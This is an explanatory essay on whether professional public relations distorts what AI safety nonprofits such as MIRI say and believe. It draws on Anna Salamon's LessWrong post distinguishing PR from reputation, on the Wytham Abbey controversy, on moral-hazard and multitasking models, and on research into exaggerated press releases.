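# Public relations and the AI safety movement: does professional communications work distort a research group's views?

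## What public relations work is, and what moral hazard means

Since about 2010, people who research the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have disagreed over whether their organisations should use professional public relations. Most of these organisations are small nonprofits. They believe AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Few outsiders took these views seriously when the disagreement began, so the organisations already had to think about how to present them. One side argues that managing public reaction distorts what a group says and eventually what it believes, which makes its research of little use. The other side answers that even correct warnings must be heard to prevent harm, and that a group which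 neglects outreach loses allies, money and political influence.

Six organisations recur in the dispute:

- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.
- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies and in 2023 published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems.
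- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk in the same year.
- ControlAI is a campaign group that lobbies legislators for limits on the development of superintelligence.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and other services for effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good.
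- Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Much of the argument took place on two websites. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009, is a group blog about reasoning and AI where readers vote on posts and reply at length. The EA Forum, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, is a similar site for the effective altruism movement. Staff of the organisations above write on both sites and criticise one another there, so journalists can read much of what other organisations would keep in internal memos.

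### What a communications professional does

Public relations (PR) is paid or organised work to shape how outsiders see an organisation. It is one part of communications, the wider activity of explaining an organisation's work and views to outsiders. The Fire Standards Board's *Glossary of Terms* (2022), written for fire services in England, also classes PR as one part of communications. A researcher who writes a plain summary of a technical result for the group's website is doing communications. If a colleague then tests three headlines on survey respondents and keeps the one that leaves them most sympathetic to the group, the colleague is doing PR.

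In a small research nonprofit, one or two people do all of this work, or the director does it between other duties. Press contacts are the most familiar part. The press officer keeps a list of reporters who cover AI, sends them a paper a few days early on condition that they hold the story until a set date, and finds a researcher who can talk before the deadline. In interview training, a colleague plays the journalist, then watches the recording with the researcher and helps cut the answers down to sentences an editor will keep. They also rehearse responses to hostile questions and to questions about topics the organisation would rather not discuss.

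Message testing uses randomised experiments to compare wordings. The tester randomly splits survey respondents into groups, shows each group a different wording, then asks everyone the same questions and compares the answers. The winning wording is the one that moved people furthest in the direction the organisation wanted. The procedure doesn't measure accuracy, so somebody has to check that separately. In advertising, the organisation buys space or airtime and chooses the words itself, with no reporter in between.

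Public relations work also includes responding to scandals, such as when a donor turns out to be a fraudster or an old email leaks. Someone has to establish what happened, decide who will speak, draft a statement and judge how much to admit while many of the facts are still unknown.

Outsiders see only some of this work. In *Why do people find it so hard to understand what we do* (Influence, 2024), Anne Nicholls, a British PR consultant and former teacher, retells the story of a ten-minute call that Keir Starmer made to Donald Trump after the attempt on Trump's life. Starmer's communications team had planned the call with the Foreign Office, Buckingham Palace and the British ambassador, though nobody scripted the conversation. In a research group, the equivalent might be privately advising the director to leave out a paragraph. The PRCA (2026), the trade body for British PR firms, considers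 this kind of advice central to the job and says practitioners help leaders decide what to say, how to say it and "whether to speak at all".

The profession's own definitions centre on reputation. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), the professional body for British practitioners, defines PR as "the discipline which looks after reputation" and gives its purpose as winning people's understanding and backing and affecting what they think and do. It also describes a planned and sustained effort to maintain goodwill and mutual understanding between an organisation and its publics. A companion sentence, which Bailey quotes in *Public relations as reputation management*, explains reputation as the result of "what you do, what you say, and what others say about you". Bailey, a former PR lecturer, adds that an older version of the institute's definition did not mention reputation.

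The CIPR's definition puts "what you do" first, and a defender of PR can fairly point to that. By that definition, an adviser who tells a client to behave better is doing PR as much as one who tells the client to phrase things better. But neither the CIPR's definition nor the PRCA's core definition mentions accuracy. Both bodies deal with honesty elsewhere. The CIPR has a code of conduct that binds all its members, who number nearly 11,000 according to its *Our vision and strategy*. The PRCA has a list of principles, one of which is that content should be fact-checked, balanced and fair. When the PRCA circulated a draft of its new definition in January 2026, some of its own members complained that it had no explicit ethics, and one wanted it to acknowledge the practitioner's duty to challenge leaders where necessary. The PRCA put ethics into the longer version and the principles, but the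 core definition, which is meant to stand alone, still ends with "long-term value creation and commercial growth".

The CIPR and Anna Salamon, a critic of PR from within the AI safety community, use the word "reputation" differently. For the CIPR, it covers whatever other people come to think of an organisation, for any reason. Salamon uses it more narrowly, to mean being known for keeping a fixed standard, and contrasts this with managing whatever reaction one expects. So both can defend reputation and still disagree about PR.

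### Moral hazard, and whom a nonprofit answers to

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences of carelessness or cannot observe the carelessness. The term comes from insurance. Suppose a driver owns a car worth $20,000, and his chance of wrecking it this year is 1 percent if he drives carefully and 2 percent if he drives carelessly. Carelessness therefore costs $200 a year on average. He finds careful driving a nuisance and would pay $50 a year to avoid it. Without insurance he drives carefully, because $200 is more than $50. With full insurance the insurer bears the $200, so he drives carelessly, and the insurer has to raise the premium to cover the extra wrecks. If the policy instead makes him pay the first $6,000 of any loss, carelessness costs him $60 a year. That is just enough to make careful driving worthwhile, but he also carries part of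 the risk that he bought insurance to avoid.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular introduction to that year's economics prize, explains that moral hazard arises when the parties' interests conflict and one party cannot fully observe what the other does. Full insurance would do no harm if everyone took equal care whether or not they bore the loss. Even if they didn't, an insurer who could see every careless act could write a contract that covered true accidents and excluded losses caused by recklessness.

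Economists describe moral hazard more generally as a problem between a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. The principal bears some of the consequences of the agent's actions but cannot see all of them. An employee is an agent in this sense, and the employer is the principal. The problem can arise without bad intent on either side, just as an insured driver may stop taking precautions that no longer benefit him without planning to crash.

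A nonprofit is an agent too, with more principals than most. Donors pay for its work, and members lend it their time and their names. The public also has a stake, especially when the subject is human extinction, because a missed danger or a false alarm would harm everyone. Mason's *Common Agency in Nonprofit Advocacy Organizations* lists board members, donors and volunteers, funders, the media and policy makers as people whom the leaders of such organizations must contend with. Economists call an arrangement in which one agent has several principals "common agency". These principals want different things. For example, a reporter on deadline wants a striking sentence, while a legislator's aide wants a claim that will not cause embarrassment later.

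The board is legally responsible for overseeing the organisation on behalf of all of them. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Who Owns Your Nonprofit* (2002) reports that over 70 percent of the nonprofit board members interviewed believed they were accountable only to their board or to no one. The figure is old and concerns what board members believe about their duties, which may differ from how they carry them out. Still, it offers little reassurance to a donor who assumes that someone inside the organisation is checking on her behalf.

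Someone who pays for research on extinction risk cannot check the result the way a car owner can check a repair by driving the car. She gets reports, and if no catastrophe follows, she cannot tell whether the research helped, whether the danger was ever real, or whether everybody was lucky. To judge the technical claims, she would need the expertise she is paying for. She mostly has to rely on the group's account of itself in its newsletters, interviews and annual reviews, which a communications professional writes or edits.

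Legal scholars once saw the nonprofit form as a partial answer. In Henry Hansmann's contract-failure theory, people who cannot judge quality prefer a nonprofit because the law forbids it to pay out profits, so its managers gain less by cheating. Recent work challenges the theory. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that buyers in Hansmann's main examples now know far more (rankings, for instance, give university applicants plenty of information) and that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can judge very little. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms.

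Rankings are little help to donors in AI safety, who cannot use them to check whether a group's estimate of extinction risk is right. And a ban on paying out profits does not remove the rewards that could tempt a research group, such as a bigger budget, an invitation to testify or a friendly newspaper profile.

The insurance analogy is usable for AI safety groups, though weaker than in the textbook case. Moral hazard requires a conflict of interests, and the staff of these groups seem to have very little conflict with the public, because if they are right about the danger and fail to prevent it, they die along with everybody else. But one press release makes almost no difference to anyone's chance of survival, while it may make quite a large difference to next year's grant. A sincere person can therefore feel the financial incentive every week and the survival incentive hardly at all. How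 well the analogy fits a group depends on how much its standing and income depend on public reaction.

### Lying, saying less, and thinking differently

People who argue about PR often confuse three questions: whether it makes a group lie, whether it makes a group say less than it thinks, and whether it changes what the group thinks. Suppose a group's researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. If its spokesman tells a newspaper that the group's estimate is 2 percent, he is lying. If he calls the risk "serious" and declines to give a number, his statement may be true, but readers learn less than the group knows. In the third case, the group talks about "serious" risk for three years and notices which phrases officials dislike, and its researchers end up saying 5 percent among themselves, although no new evidence has come in. The pressure could equally raise their estimate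 if donors and reporters reward alarm.

Nicholls cites a definition of PR from a BBC podcast, "the gap between what is known in private and what is said in public", and on that view some gap is part of the job. A press officer may be right that she has never asked anyone to state a falsehood, but that answers only the charge of lying. A critic who finds that a group dropped the word "extinction" from a leaflet has shown that the group said less than it thinks, which might be cowardice or ordinary editing. Groups also have good reasons to hold things back, such as a duty of confidentiality to a source or having only ninety seconds on the radio.

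Each charge needs different evidence. To show that someone lied, one compares the statement with what the speaker knew. To show omission, one compares what members of the group say to each other with what they publish. That comparison can't detect changed beliefs, because once members' private views have shifted to match their public ones, the group looks candid, even to itself. One would have to know what its members thought earlier, and what people with the same evidence but no audience to manage came to think in the meantime. A change of mind alone proves little, since researchers are supposed to change their minds when they learn something.

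## The argument that managing public reaction corrupts judgement

People in the AI safety community who distrust PR often cite Anna Salamon's *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, a short post published on LessWrong in February 2021. About thirty later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to it. Salamon had worked at the Singularity Institute and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. She criticises a habit of thought that an organisation can fall into without hiring a press officer. She thinks that people who try to "navigate PR concerns" for themselves, their organisation or their cause end up doing harmful and confused things, while people who try to protect their reputation mostly do fine.

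### Fixed standards and expected reactions

Someone who guards her reputation, in Salamon's sense, holds to a fixed standard and wants others to know that she does. Salamon also calls reputation "honour", "brand" or "good name". Her example is the Lannisters, a family in *Game of Thrones* who make a point of always paying their debts. The standard can be complicated and unwritten. A gentleman who fought a duel in 1800 might have struggled to list the rules he was defending, but they existed in his society before anyone insulted him.

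Someone who manages PR has no such standard. She works out which words or actions might upset "people", especially journalists, and then tries to speak without upsetting them. Salamon calls this a "weirder or loopier process". She thinks it makes people prone to self-reinforcing fears of imagined dangers, and she suspects that it pulls them away from communicating anything at all. It reminds her of "Politics and the English Language", George Orwell's essay about political writers who hide their meaning behind stock phrases.

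She also thinks people feel they can judge for themselves what honour requires, so they remain free to say something. When they think about PR, they imagine a strange outside expertise, so they hire a consultant and nervously follow the advice.

As a remedy, she suggests that people who catch themselves trying to navigate PR try to think and talk about defending their "honour", "reputation" or "good name" instead, and see whether everybody involved feels clearer and freer.

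### A reporter asks for the number

Salamon doesn't work through an example. Suppose a newspaper reporter emails a research group of five people and asks how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. Privately, the five put the chance at 3, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent.

If the group guards a reputation, it decided long ago how to answer such questions. Its rule might be to give the researchers' actual estimates and say where they come from. The director replies that the estimates range from 3 to 60 percent, with 20 in the middle, and that they rest on personal judgement because nobody has a reliable method. Any colleague can check this reply against the rule in two minutes, without knowing anything about the newspaper or its readers. The group accepts that the headline may be silly.

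If the group manages PR, the press officer begins by listing people who might object. A donor may find 20 percent cranky, and a civil servant may stop returning calls. Activists may find the same figure complacent. A hostile blogger will compare it with the 60 percent that one of the researchers mentioned on a podcast last year. Wording that calms one of them annoys another, and declining to answer would look evasive. After two days and a call to a consultant, the group tells the reporter that experts disagree but the risk deserves serious attention. The reporter learns almost nothing from this statement, though all five researchers believe it.

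The example suggests why the process might reinforce itself, which Salamon does not explain. Nobody complains about the bland sentence, so the press officer concludes that caution worked. Nobody tells the donor the 20 percent figure, so the group never learns whether he would have minded. Next time, the group has no new evidence for removing anyone from its list of possible objectors, so the list is at least as long.

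The group can keep to a fixed standard without disclosing everything. It could have a rule against giving any reporter numbers, because it thinks they suggest a precision that nobody has. Its reply might then match the consultant's sentence word for word, and an outsider who read only that reply couldn't tell how the group had arrived at it. She would need to compare it with what the group told others, such as a friendly magazine, a sceptical legislator and its own donors, to see whether the substance changed with the audience.

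Standards also leave much undecided. The rule about estimates doesn't settle whether the director should talk to this reporter, or whether to open with the number or the reasoning behind it. Salamon conceded something like this in the comments. A reader had pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave seemingly good reasons for communicating less openly. She replied that people should treat the concept of PR like a skilled but very sleazy used-car salesman. They may have to deal with him if they can't practically get a car any other way, but they should watch what he slips into their beliefs. She expected attention to honour and reputation to deliver most of what people hope to get from PR, and to give them more freedom to think in the longer term. She suspected that the rest was less important than PR makes it seem, but she didn't tell anyone to ignore it.

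After that concession, she mainly advises a group to work out first what its standards require, then consider any remaining worry about reactions, and be suspicious of that worry.

### What LessWrong readers made of it

The most popular restatement came from Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, who commented under the post that the difference lies in whether you judge yourself by process or by outcome. A group that does PR needs one outcome, which is for people to think well of it. This invites what he called Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. It also exposes the group to extortion, since anyone who can threaten to be offended has leverage over it, and the most capricious person in the audience has the most. A group that follows an honourable procedure has done its job once the procedure is complete.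 Sabien expects it to gain social standing as a side effect, without aiming for it.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, noticed that Salamon and Sabien were drawing slightly different distinctions. A person can try to have a virtue, to convince others that they have it, or to win others' approval. Sabien contrasted having the virtue with seeking approval, while Salamon's contrast was closer to one between convincing people of something specific and seeking approval in general. The difference matters for research because a group that wants to be known for accurate forecasts can either make accurate forecasts or publish only the ones that came true. Salamon's definition rules out the second approach, because it requires people to meet the standard as well as be known for it. But her remedy is to switch to the word "reputation", which in its ordinary sense doesn't rule that approach out.

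Another commenter thought organisations would find it easier to agree on PR than on honour. He argued that people disagree deeply, and perhaps unresolvably, about what is honourable, while a poll could probably settle most disputes about good PR. He therefore expected an interest in PR to be a stable trait of organisations and an interest in honour to be fragile and precious. Salamon mostly disagreed, arguing that a company can want to be known for products that don't break, or for reliable fact-checking, and its staff can settle what that requires. She added that if PR were easy to settle, people wouldn't be so spooked by it or so ready to defer to consultants. In a scandal the mob's reaction keeps changing, so there is no fixed opinion to measure with a poll.

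She is probably right about scandals, where each person's anger depends on how angry everyone else seems to be. But a group writing a leaflet can test two wordings on a thousand strangers to learn how they react, and may well find that the word it was afraid to use bothers hardly anyone. That sort of PR work could relieve unfounded fears about public reaction, though it would not make the chosen wording any truer.

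Bensinger took up the moving target a month later in *Politics is way too meta* (March 2021), which links to Salamon's post. He argued that political discussion spends too much time on how things will look and too little on what happened and whether it was good or bad. A commentator who has no opinion of a candidate's tax plan can still discuss whether voters will dislike it, and voters who are listening may base their opinions on what he says. Everyone is then reporting how they expect everyone else to react, and nobody needs to have looked at the plan. A research group that chooses its public estimate according to what officials will find credible is in a similar position if those officials rely on research groups to learn what is credible.

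A former member of the CIPR defended the profession by posting the institute's definition, which centres on reputation. Another reader took this to mean that PR and reputation ought to be the same thing, and asked how many British companies and agencies practised PR in this way. The practitioner replied that reputation is an asset and PR is the work that makes it more valuable. He knew of no data on how many practised it this way, but his rough guess was that larger organisations were more likely to. His definition shows that an honest practitioner can do the job without the habit that Salamon describes, but neither of them had figures on how common that habit is.

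Some readers thought that honour works only in front of a fair audience. One wrote that PR deals with antagonists who will twist what you say, whereas talk of honour assumes listeners who care about honour and judge with integrity. Somebody answered that integrity means keeping your principles even when they appeal to nobody. That is true, but keeping your principles doesn't protect you. Another commenter mentioned Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who introduced hand-washing in maternity wards and was ridiculed for it by Vienna's medical establishment. One reader admired a novelist's line about guarding your honour and letting your reputation "fall where it will". Someone replied that the aristocrat who speaks the line has a fortune and friends in government, and that the policy works only if no one has power over you.

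Donors have that power over a nonprofit. A group can still choose to speak plainly despite the risks, as MIRI openly did in its 2024 communications strategy. It accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, and it wanted to keep its "reputation as straight shooters". MIRI could take this risk partly because it already had supporters who valued bluntness. A new organisation with one nervous funder might not survive long enough to earn that reputation.

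Another commenter pointed out that the word "honour" has a violent history. Men in the American South answered insults with bloodshed to defend their honour, and the duellist in Salamon's own example risked killing someone. The commenter guessed that she meant something fairly specific, but feared the results if most people took her advice literally. He also thought that silence is often wise, such as when police question a suspect, and that much good PR advice amounts to telling clients not to say really stupid things.

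The objection is serious for researchers because a fixed standard can be a bad one. A group might become known for a rule of conduct, such as reporting whatever its researchers currently believe, or for a conclusion, such as that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Either could pass for a "brand", but they create opposite incentives if new evidence makes the researchers more optimistic. A group known for the rule improves its reputation by publishing the change, while a group known for the conclusion could lose the supporters who came because of it. Salamon's distinction protects judgement only where the standard governs how the group works and leaves its conclusions open.

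One reader called the distinction "largely illusory". He saw a continuum from flimsier standards, such as brand, to firmer ones, such as contract law and kept promises, and thought they all depended on society continuing to understand them in the same way. He wrote that five people asked what honour is would give at least three answers. Bensinger partly agreed, since PR culture also has fixed standards at any given moment, and wondered whether the difference lay in people's attitude towards those standards.

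There is surely a continuum, but a group that rewrites its estimate for each newspaper is far from one that publishes the same estimate everywhere, and a donor has good reason to care which of them she is paying. The objection does weaken the hope that a group can move from one end to the other by changing its vocabulary, because a nervous director can worry about "our reputation" and mean exactly what he used to mean by "PR".

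### The charge of moral hazard

The dispute returned in April 2022 with *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a post by MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky. He treated human survival as very unlikely and advised readers to think of their work as dying with dignity. In the post, an imagined questioner proposes lying about how much hope there is in order to gain resources. Yudkowsky answers that this wouldn't work, and that people you had misled would have no reason to believe you if a real chance ever appeared. This is an argument from reputation in Salamon's sense, because people would listen then only if you had a record of telling them the truth.

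In the comments, a critic complained that the community kept alienating people but refused the obvious solution of hiring PR professionals. He recalled that Salamon had somewhere alleged a "moral hazard" in professional PR without explaining it, and that everyone had agreed with her. This was his reading of her; her post doesn't use the phrase, and many readers disagreed with her in the comments under her post. He was right that a claim of moral hazard needs an explanation, and two people tried to give him one.

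jeronimo196, a LessWrong user, located the hazard in the "filter between what you believe and what you say publicly". The better the PR a group aims for, he argued, the less honest it can be, until perfect PR leaves no honesty at all. The critic replied that honesty is different from frankness, and that good PR doesn't require anyone to lie. *Virtues related to honesty*, a LessWrong post about such distinctions, uses other words for the same pair: *Virtues related to honesty* defines honesty as not giving false information and forthrightness as a tendency not to hold back relevant true information. jeronimo196 dismissed the point as semantics. It is more than that, because the press officer in the example above told the reporter nothing false.

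But holding things back makes silence uninformative. If a person is forthright, others can fairly assume that she has no strong objection to a plan she hasn't criticised. They can't assume this once they know that she filters what she says. A government official who hears no number from a research group can't tell whether it has none, has a low one, or has one so high that the press officer removed it.

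A commenter who had worked in communications gave the critic a better answer. He agreed that the problem was important and said it was one reason he tried to be polite. But he argued that a group still working out what is true can't give up much of its ability to think for the sake of acting together, as a group that already knows its plan can. He mentioned earlier complaints about PR in effective altruism. People had overstated how well certain charitable programmes worked, which distorted comparisons between programmes, one of the movement's central purposes.

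The critic proposed that members could speak freely in private but filter what they said in public and officially. That would suit a company better than a field that does much of its thinking on public websites, where a student in one country can correct a senior researcher in another. If everyone there writes with a journalist in mind, the student sees only the filtered version and corrects the wrong argument. The critic also wanted more than polite official statements. He said other representatives "must be prevented from saying nasty things", which would require someone to control what they say.

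Neither answer describes moral hazard as economists use the term, but combining them gives an explanation that does. A press officer gets credit when a story passes without trouble. If the group's statement was so vague that an official misjudged the danger, the official and the public suffer the consequences, and they can't see the paragraph that the press officer cut.

But the same reasoning applies to people who refuse PR. A researcher who enjoys shocking outsiders gains admirers on LessWrong and suffers no consequences when colleagues he never meets lose a meeting with a minister because of it. At the end of the exchange, the critic said that "One thing being bad doesn't make another good" and that having no filters is also hazardous.

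### Wytham Abbey

The effective altruism movement had a chance to apply Salamon's advice in December 2022, when an argument broke out over Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor near Oxford. The charity Effective Ventures had bought it for a little under £15 million as a venue for workshops. The charity was formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name it shared with the team within it that runs the EA Forum. *The New Yorker* had mentioned the purchase in August, but few people noticed until Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, tweeted about it a month after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. A shocked reader then asked on the forum, in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey* (2022), why anyone had approved the purchase.

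Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the project and raised the money, replied at length. As a mathematician, he had been impressed by specialist conference centres, and he thought a place where researchers could explore ideas without organising their own logistics would be valuable. He had visited two other properties, priced at about £6 million and £9 million, but they needed repairs that would have cost millions and probably taken years. He estimated that, for events that would happen anyway, buying would cost somewhere between moderately less and slightly more than renting venues. He admitted he was a little nervous about how the purchase would look, but he thought it better to be guided by what is good than by what looks good. The forum page links to Salamon's post, and Cotton-Barratt's reasoning closely follows her advice.

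By 12 December another forum post, *You should factor optics into EV calculations*, had disputed that position. EV stands for expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that buying a venue produces £2 million more benefit than renting one but carries a 10 percent chance of a scandal that costs the movement £30 million in donations. The expected loss from scandal is £3 million, so the purchase does more harm than good on average, but a group that ignores appearances will still buy the venue. Salamon's worry applies to the probability and cost of the scandal, which are guesses about how strangers will react. People will overestimate them if they are nervous and underestimate them if they badly want the building.

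Here, the advice to guard a reputation conflicted with the advice to ignore optics. Effective altruists were known for showing in numbers that money does more good in one place than in another, and critics replying to Cotton-Barratt's answer judged his defence by that standard. One remarked that he could have written nearly the same defence if the building had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. Others asked why the charity had explained the decision only after a hostile tweet. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* conceded that the charity could have communicated more cleverly, but was more concerned with its decision process and transparency: "Not about appearing virtuous, but about being virtuous." On Salamon's definition, these critics were defending the movement's reputation. If Cotton-Barratt had heeded the twinge about appearances that he dismissed, he might have noticed that the public case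 for the purchase was weak.

In 2024, the board of Effective Ventures decided to sell Wytham Abbey after input from the major donors, according to *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* (2024). Open Philanthropy had funded the purchase on the agreement that it could ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough, and it had done so. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the real reason was PR. He expected the building either to stand empty for years or to sell at a large discount, so he thought closing it immediately was a bad deal. He compared the decision to a charity evaluator dropping its best charity because it works on sanitation, which donors find disgusting. He also said that Open Philanthropy staff had told him they now gave optics much more weight in their grants. He warned that if a funder visibly gives in to an online mob, other mobs will try the same thing.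 Sabien had made the same point about extortion three years earlier.

A defender of the sale replied in the same discussion that leaders must also consider morale. Local organisers had lost their funding and then had to defend "the castle", as people called it, to their friends. Another commenter found the word "optics" insulting to the public. He argued that when an organisation spends a fortune on what looks like a vanity project and won't show its calculations, it is rational for outsiders to conclude that it is badly run.

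Cotton-Barratt disputed that PR had been the main reason for the decision. He didn't know the details of Open Philanthropy's assessment, but he understood that the decision was based on a proper cost-benefit analysis. He had underestimated staff and maintenance costs, the venue had hosted somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped, and money had become scarcer after FTX. He wrote that PR may influence a decision but shouldn't drive it, so a group can change course for PR reasons on unimportant matters but should resist doing so on its central purpose. He had once found it distasteful, almost immoral, to model what others might think of him or his organisations, but he now considered that a mistake. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, regretted not giving PR risks more weight on a grant that was already marginal.

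Effective Ventures completed the sale on 11 November 2025, at a loss. Under Guy Raveh's *Quick takes* on the EA Forum, a commenter observed that the people who had confidently ruled out a loss understood the property market and the running costs less well than many of the critics. So the suspicion that Cotton-Barratt had treated as a matter of appearances contained some information about the investment. The loss doesn't prove that the purchase was unwise when he made it, since FTX's collapse changed the finances and the pressure to sell lowered the price. The sale also doesn't show whether concern for PR distorts judgement, because Open Philanthropy had both a financial and a reputational reason for it.

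### What Salamon shows and what she asserts

Salamon and Sabien do establish that checking a statement against a rule is a different procedure from adjusting it to expected reactions. Adjusting has no natural stopping point, because one can always imagine another offended reader, and it gives the most influence to whoever takes offence most easily. Both points follow from the description of the procedure, so they don't need survey evidence.

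She claims that people in real organisations who follow it become confused or fall silent, but she gives no example, and she marked part of the claim with "I think?". Akash, a LessWrong user who works on AI safety, returned to the post at least twice and found that it named a problem he had. In his January 2023 review, he wished that she had told stories from her own life and said more about how to acquire the better habit. Another reviewer agreed that keeping a standard is a bounded task, while avoiding all upset is unbounded. He wasn't sure that "honour" and "PR" were the best names for them, and he would present the part about jumping at shadows as something for readers to check in themselves. These reviews show that some intelligent people recognised the experience. But they come from readers who liked the post enough to review it, and they are weak evidence of how often the habit does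 harm or whether changing the word prevents it.

The weakest step in the argument is from guarded speech to worse judgement. A press officer who spends two days on an empty sentence has wasted that time and left a reporter uninformed, but a researcher in the same group may still put the chance of extinction at 20 percent. For PR to distort research, the press office's caution has to affect her estimate, and Salamon doesn't explain how it would.

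## How communications work could change what a group says and believes

PR could change a researcher's estimate, or the care she takes over it, in at least four ways. It can make mistakes less damaging to the group. It can give staff a target, such as the number of news stories, while nobody counts the errors. It can hide unfavourable findings from colleagues as well as the public. And people who regularly argue for a position may become more convinced of it than their evidence warrants. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

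### Mistakes that PR can repair

Suppose a research group is about to publish a forecast and could first spend two weeks having outsiders check it. Let p be the amount by which checking lowers the chance of a damaging error, L the reputation the group loses if it makes one, r the share of that loss that PR can repair, and c the cost of checking. A group that thinks only of its own losses will check when

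pL(1 − r) > c

The left side is the reputational damage the group can expect to avoid by checking, not counting the part a press officer would repair anyway.

Suppose p = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 15. Without PR (r = 0), checking saves 20 and costs 15, so the group checks. If PR can repair 40 percent of the damage (r = 0.4), checking saves only 12, so the group skips it. The group stops checking when r rises above 0.25.

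Now suppose the chance of an error is 10 percent with checking and 30 percent without. Before it had PR, the careful group expected to lose 10 to errors and spend 15 on checking, for a total of 25. With PR, it stops checking and expects to lose 18, so it is better off by 7, minus the press officer's pay. If every error also causes 200 of harm to people who relied on the forecast, their expected harm rises from 20 to 60. Like the insured driver, the group takes more risk because it knows beforehand that help will be available. A group that hires its first crisis consultant after a scandal has already decided whether to check.

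Fairly small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Suppose the researchers would give up 20 to avoid being wrong even if nobody found out. PR can't repair that loss, so with r at 0.4 checking is worth 0.2 × (60 + 20) = 16, and they still check. People who joined a nonprofit because they fear human extinction probably mind being wrong more than most employees do. Or suppose PR makes the group famous, which doubles what it can lose. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 200 × 0.6 = 24, so the group has more reason to be careful than it did before it became famous.

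PR encourages carelessness when it repairs damage that a group deserved, but correcting false stories gives the group more reason to check its forecasts. Suppose a wrong forecast loses the group 100, and a right one still has a 50 percent chance of losing it 100 because of a false story. Being right then saves the group only 50 on average. If checking makes the forecast 20 percentage points more likely to be right, it is worth 10, and the group decides that this is too little to justify the effort. If a press officer gets false stories corrected, so that the chance of losing 100 despite being right falls to 10 percent, being right saves 90 and checking is worth 18, which is enough for the group to start checking again.

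The nearest evidence comes from companies. In 2009 Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen tested whether corporate charity works as a kind of reputation insurance by studying firms' share prices after lawsuits and regulatory action. Firms with a record of programmes that benefited society at large lost less value, while programmes aimed at the firms' own trading partners gave no such protection. So r is probably above zero for big companies. But share prices don't show whether the protected firms went on to take less care, which they would have to do for there to be moral hazard. For research nonprofits, the idea that PR makes groups careless still rests on the inequality and on guesses about its terms.

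### Counting readers and not errors

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In a simple version, she has two tasks and will work a fixed number of hours for a flat salary. She doesn't mind how she divides those hours, so she divides them as her employer asks. If he adds even a small bonus for output on the task he can measure, she spends all her hours on that task, because time on the other earns her nothing extra. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore pay no bonus, even if he can measure one of them perfectly.

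In the standard example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to stop teaching whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a flat salary.

Suppose a communications officer has ten hours for each announcement. Each hour she spends calling reporters brings in 1,000 readers. An unchecked announcement has a 60 percent chance of containing a serious error, and each hour of checking lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. On a flat salary, she spends six hours on reporters and four on checking. She reaches 6,000 readers with a 20 percent chance of error, so on average 4,800 people read something accurate. Then the director ties her pay to readership, and she spends all ten hours on reporters. She reaches 10,000 readers with a 60 percent chance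 of error, so the average number who read something accurate falls to 4,000. The annual report shows that readership grew by two thirds. Even without a bonus, she may divide her time in much the same way if funders ask for a list of media mentions because mentions are easy to count.

Accuracy suffers in this example because checking takes time. It would suffer even with unlimited time if exaggeration itself attracted readers. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University looked for that effect in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They counted a release as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example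 by turning a finding that people who drank more wine had more cancer into a claim that wine raises the risk of cancer.

Of the releases that gave advice, 40 percent advised readers more directly than the paper did. A third of the releases on correlational research made a stronger causal claim than the paper, and 36 percent of those about animals, cells or simulations went further than the paper in applying the results to humans. Journalists mostly followed the release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't.

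The exaggerated releases were only slightly more likely to make the news. Among releases about correlational research, 57 percent of those with an exaggerated causal claim led to at least one news story, against 50 percent of the others. For advice the figures were 59 and 52 percent, and for conclusions about humans 50 and 43. All three differences favored exaggeration, but none was statistically significant. The confidence intervals leave room for an advantage of more than 20 points, so the study does not rule out a benefit. Sumner and colleagues also warned that the exaggerated releases may have promoted less newsworthy papers, in which case exaggeration could have made up for dull results.

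A press officer who wrongly believes that exaggeration brings coverage has as much reason to exaggerate as one who is right. Salamon complained about this sort of response to imagined reactions, although here it makes people say too much instead of too little.

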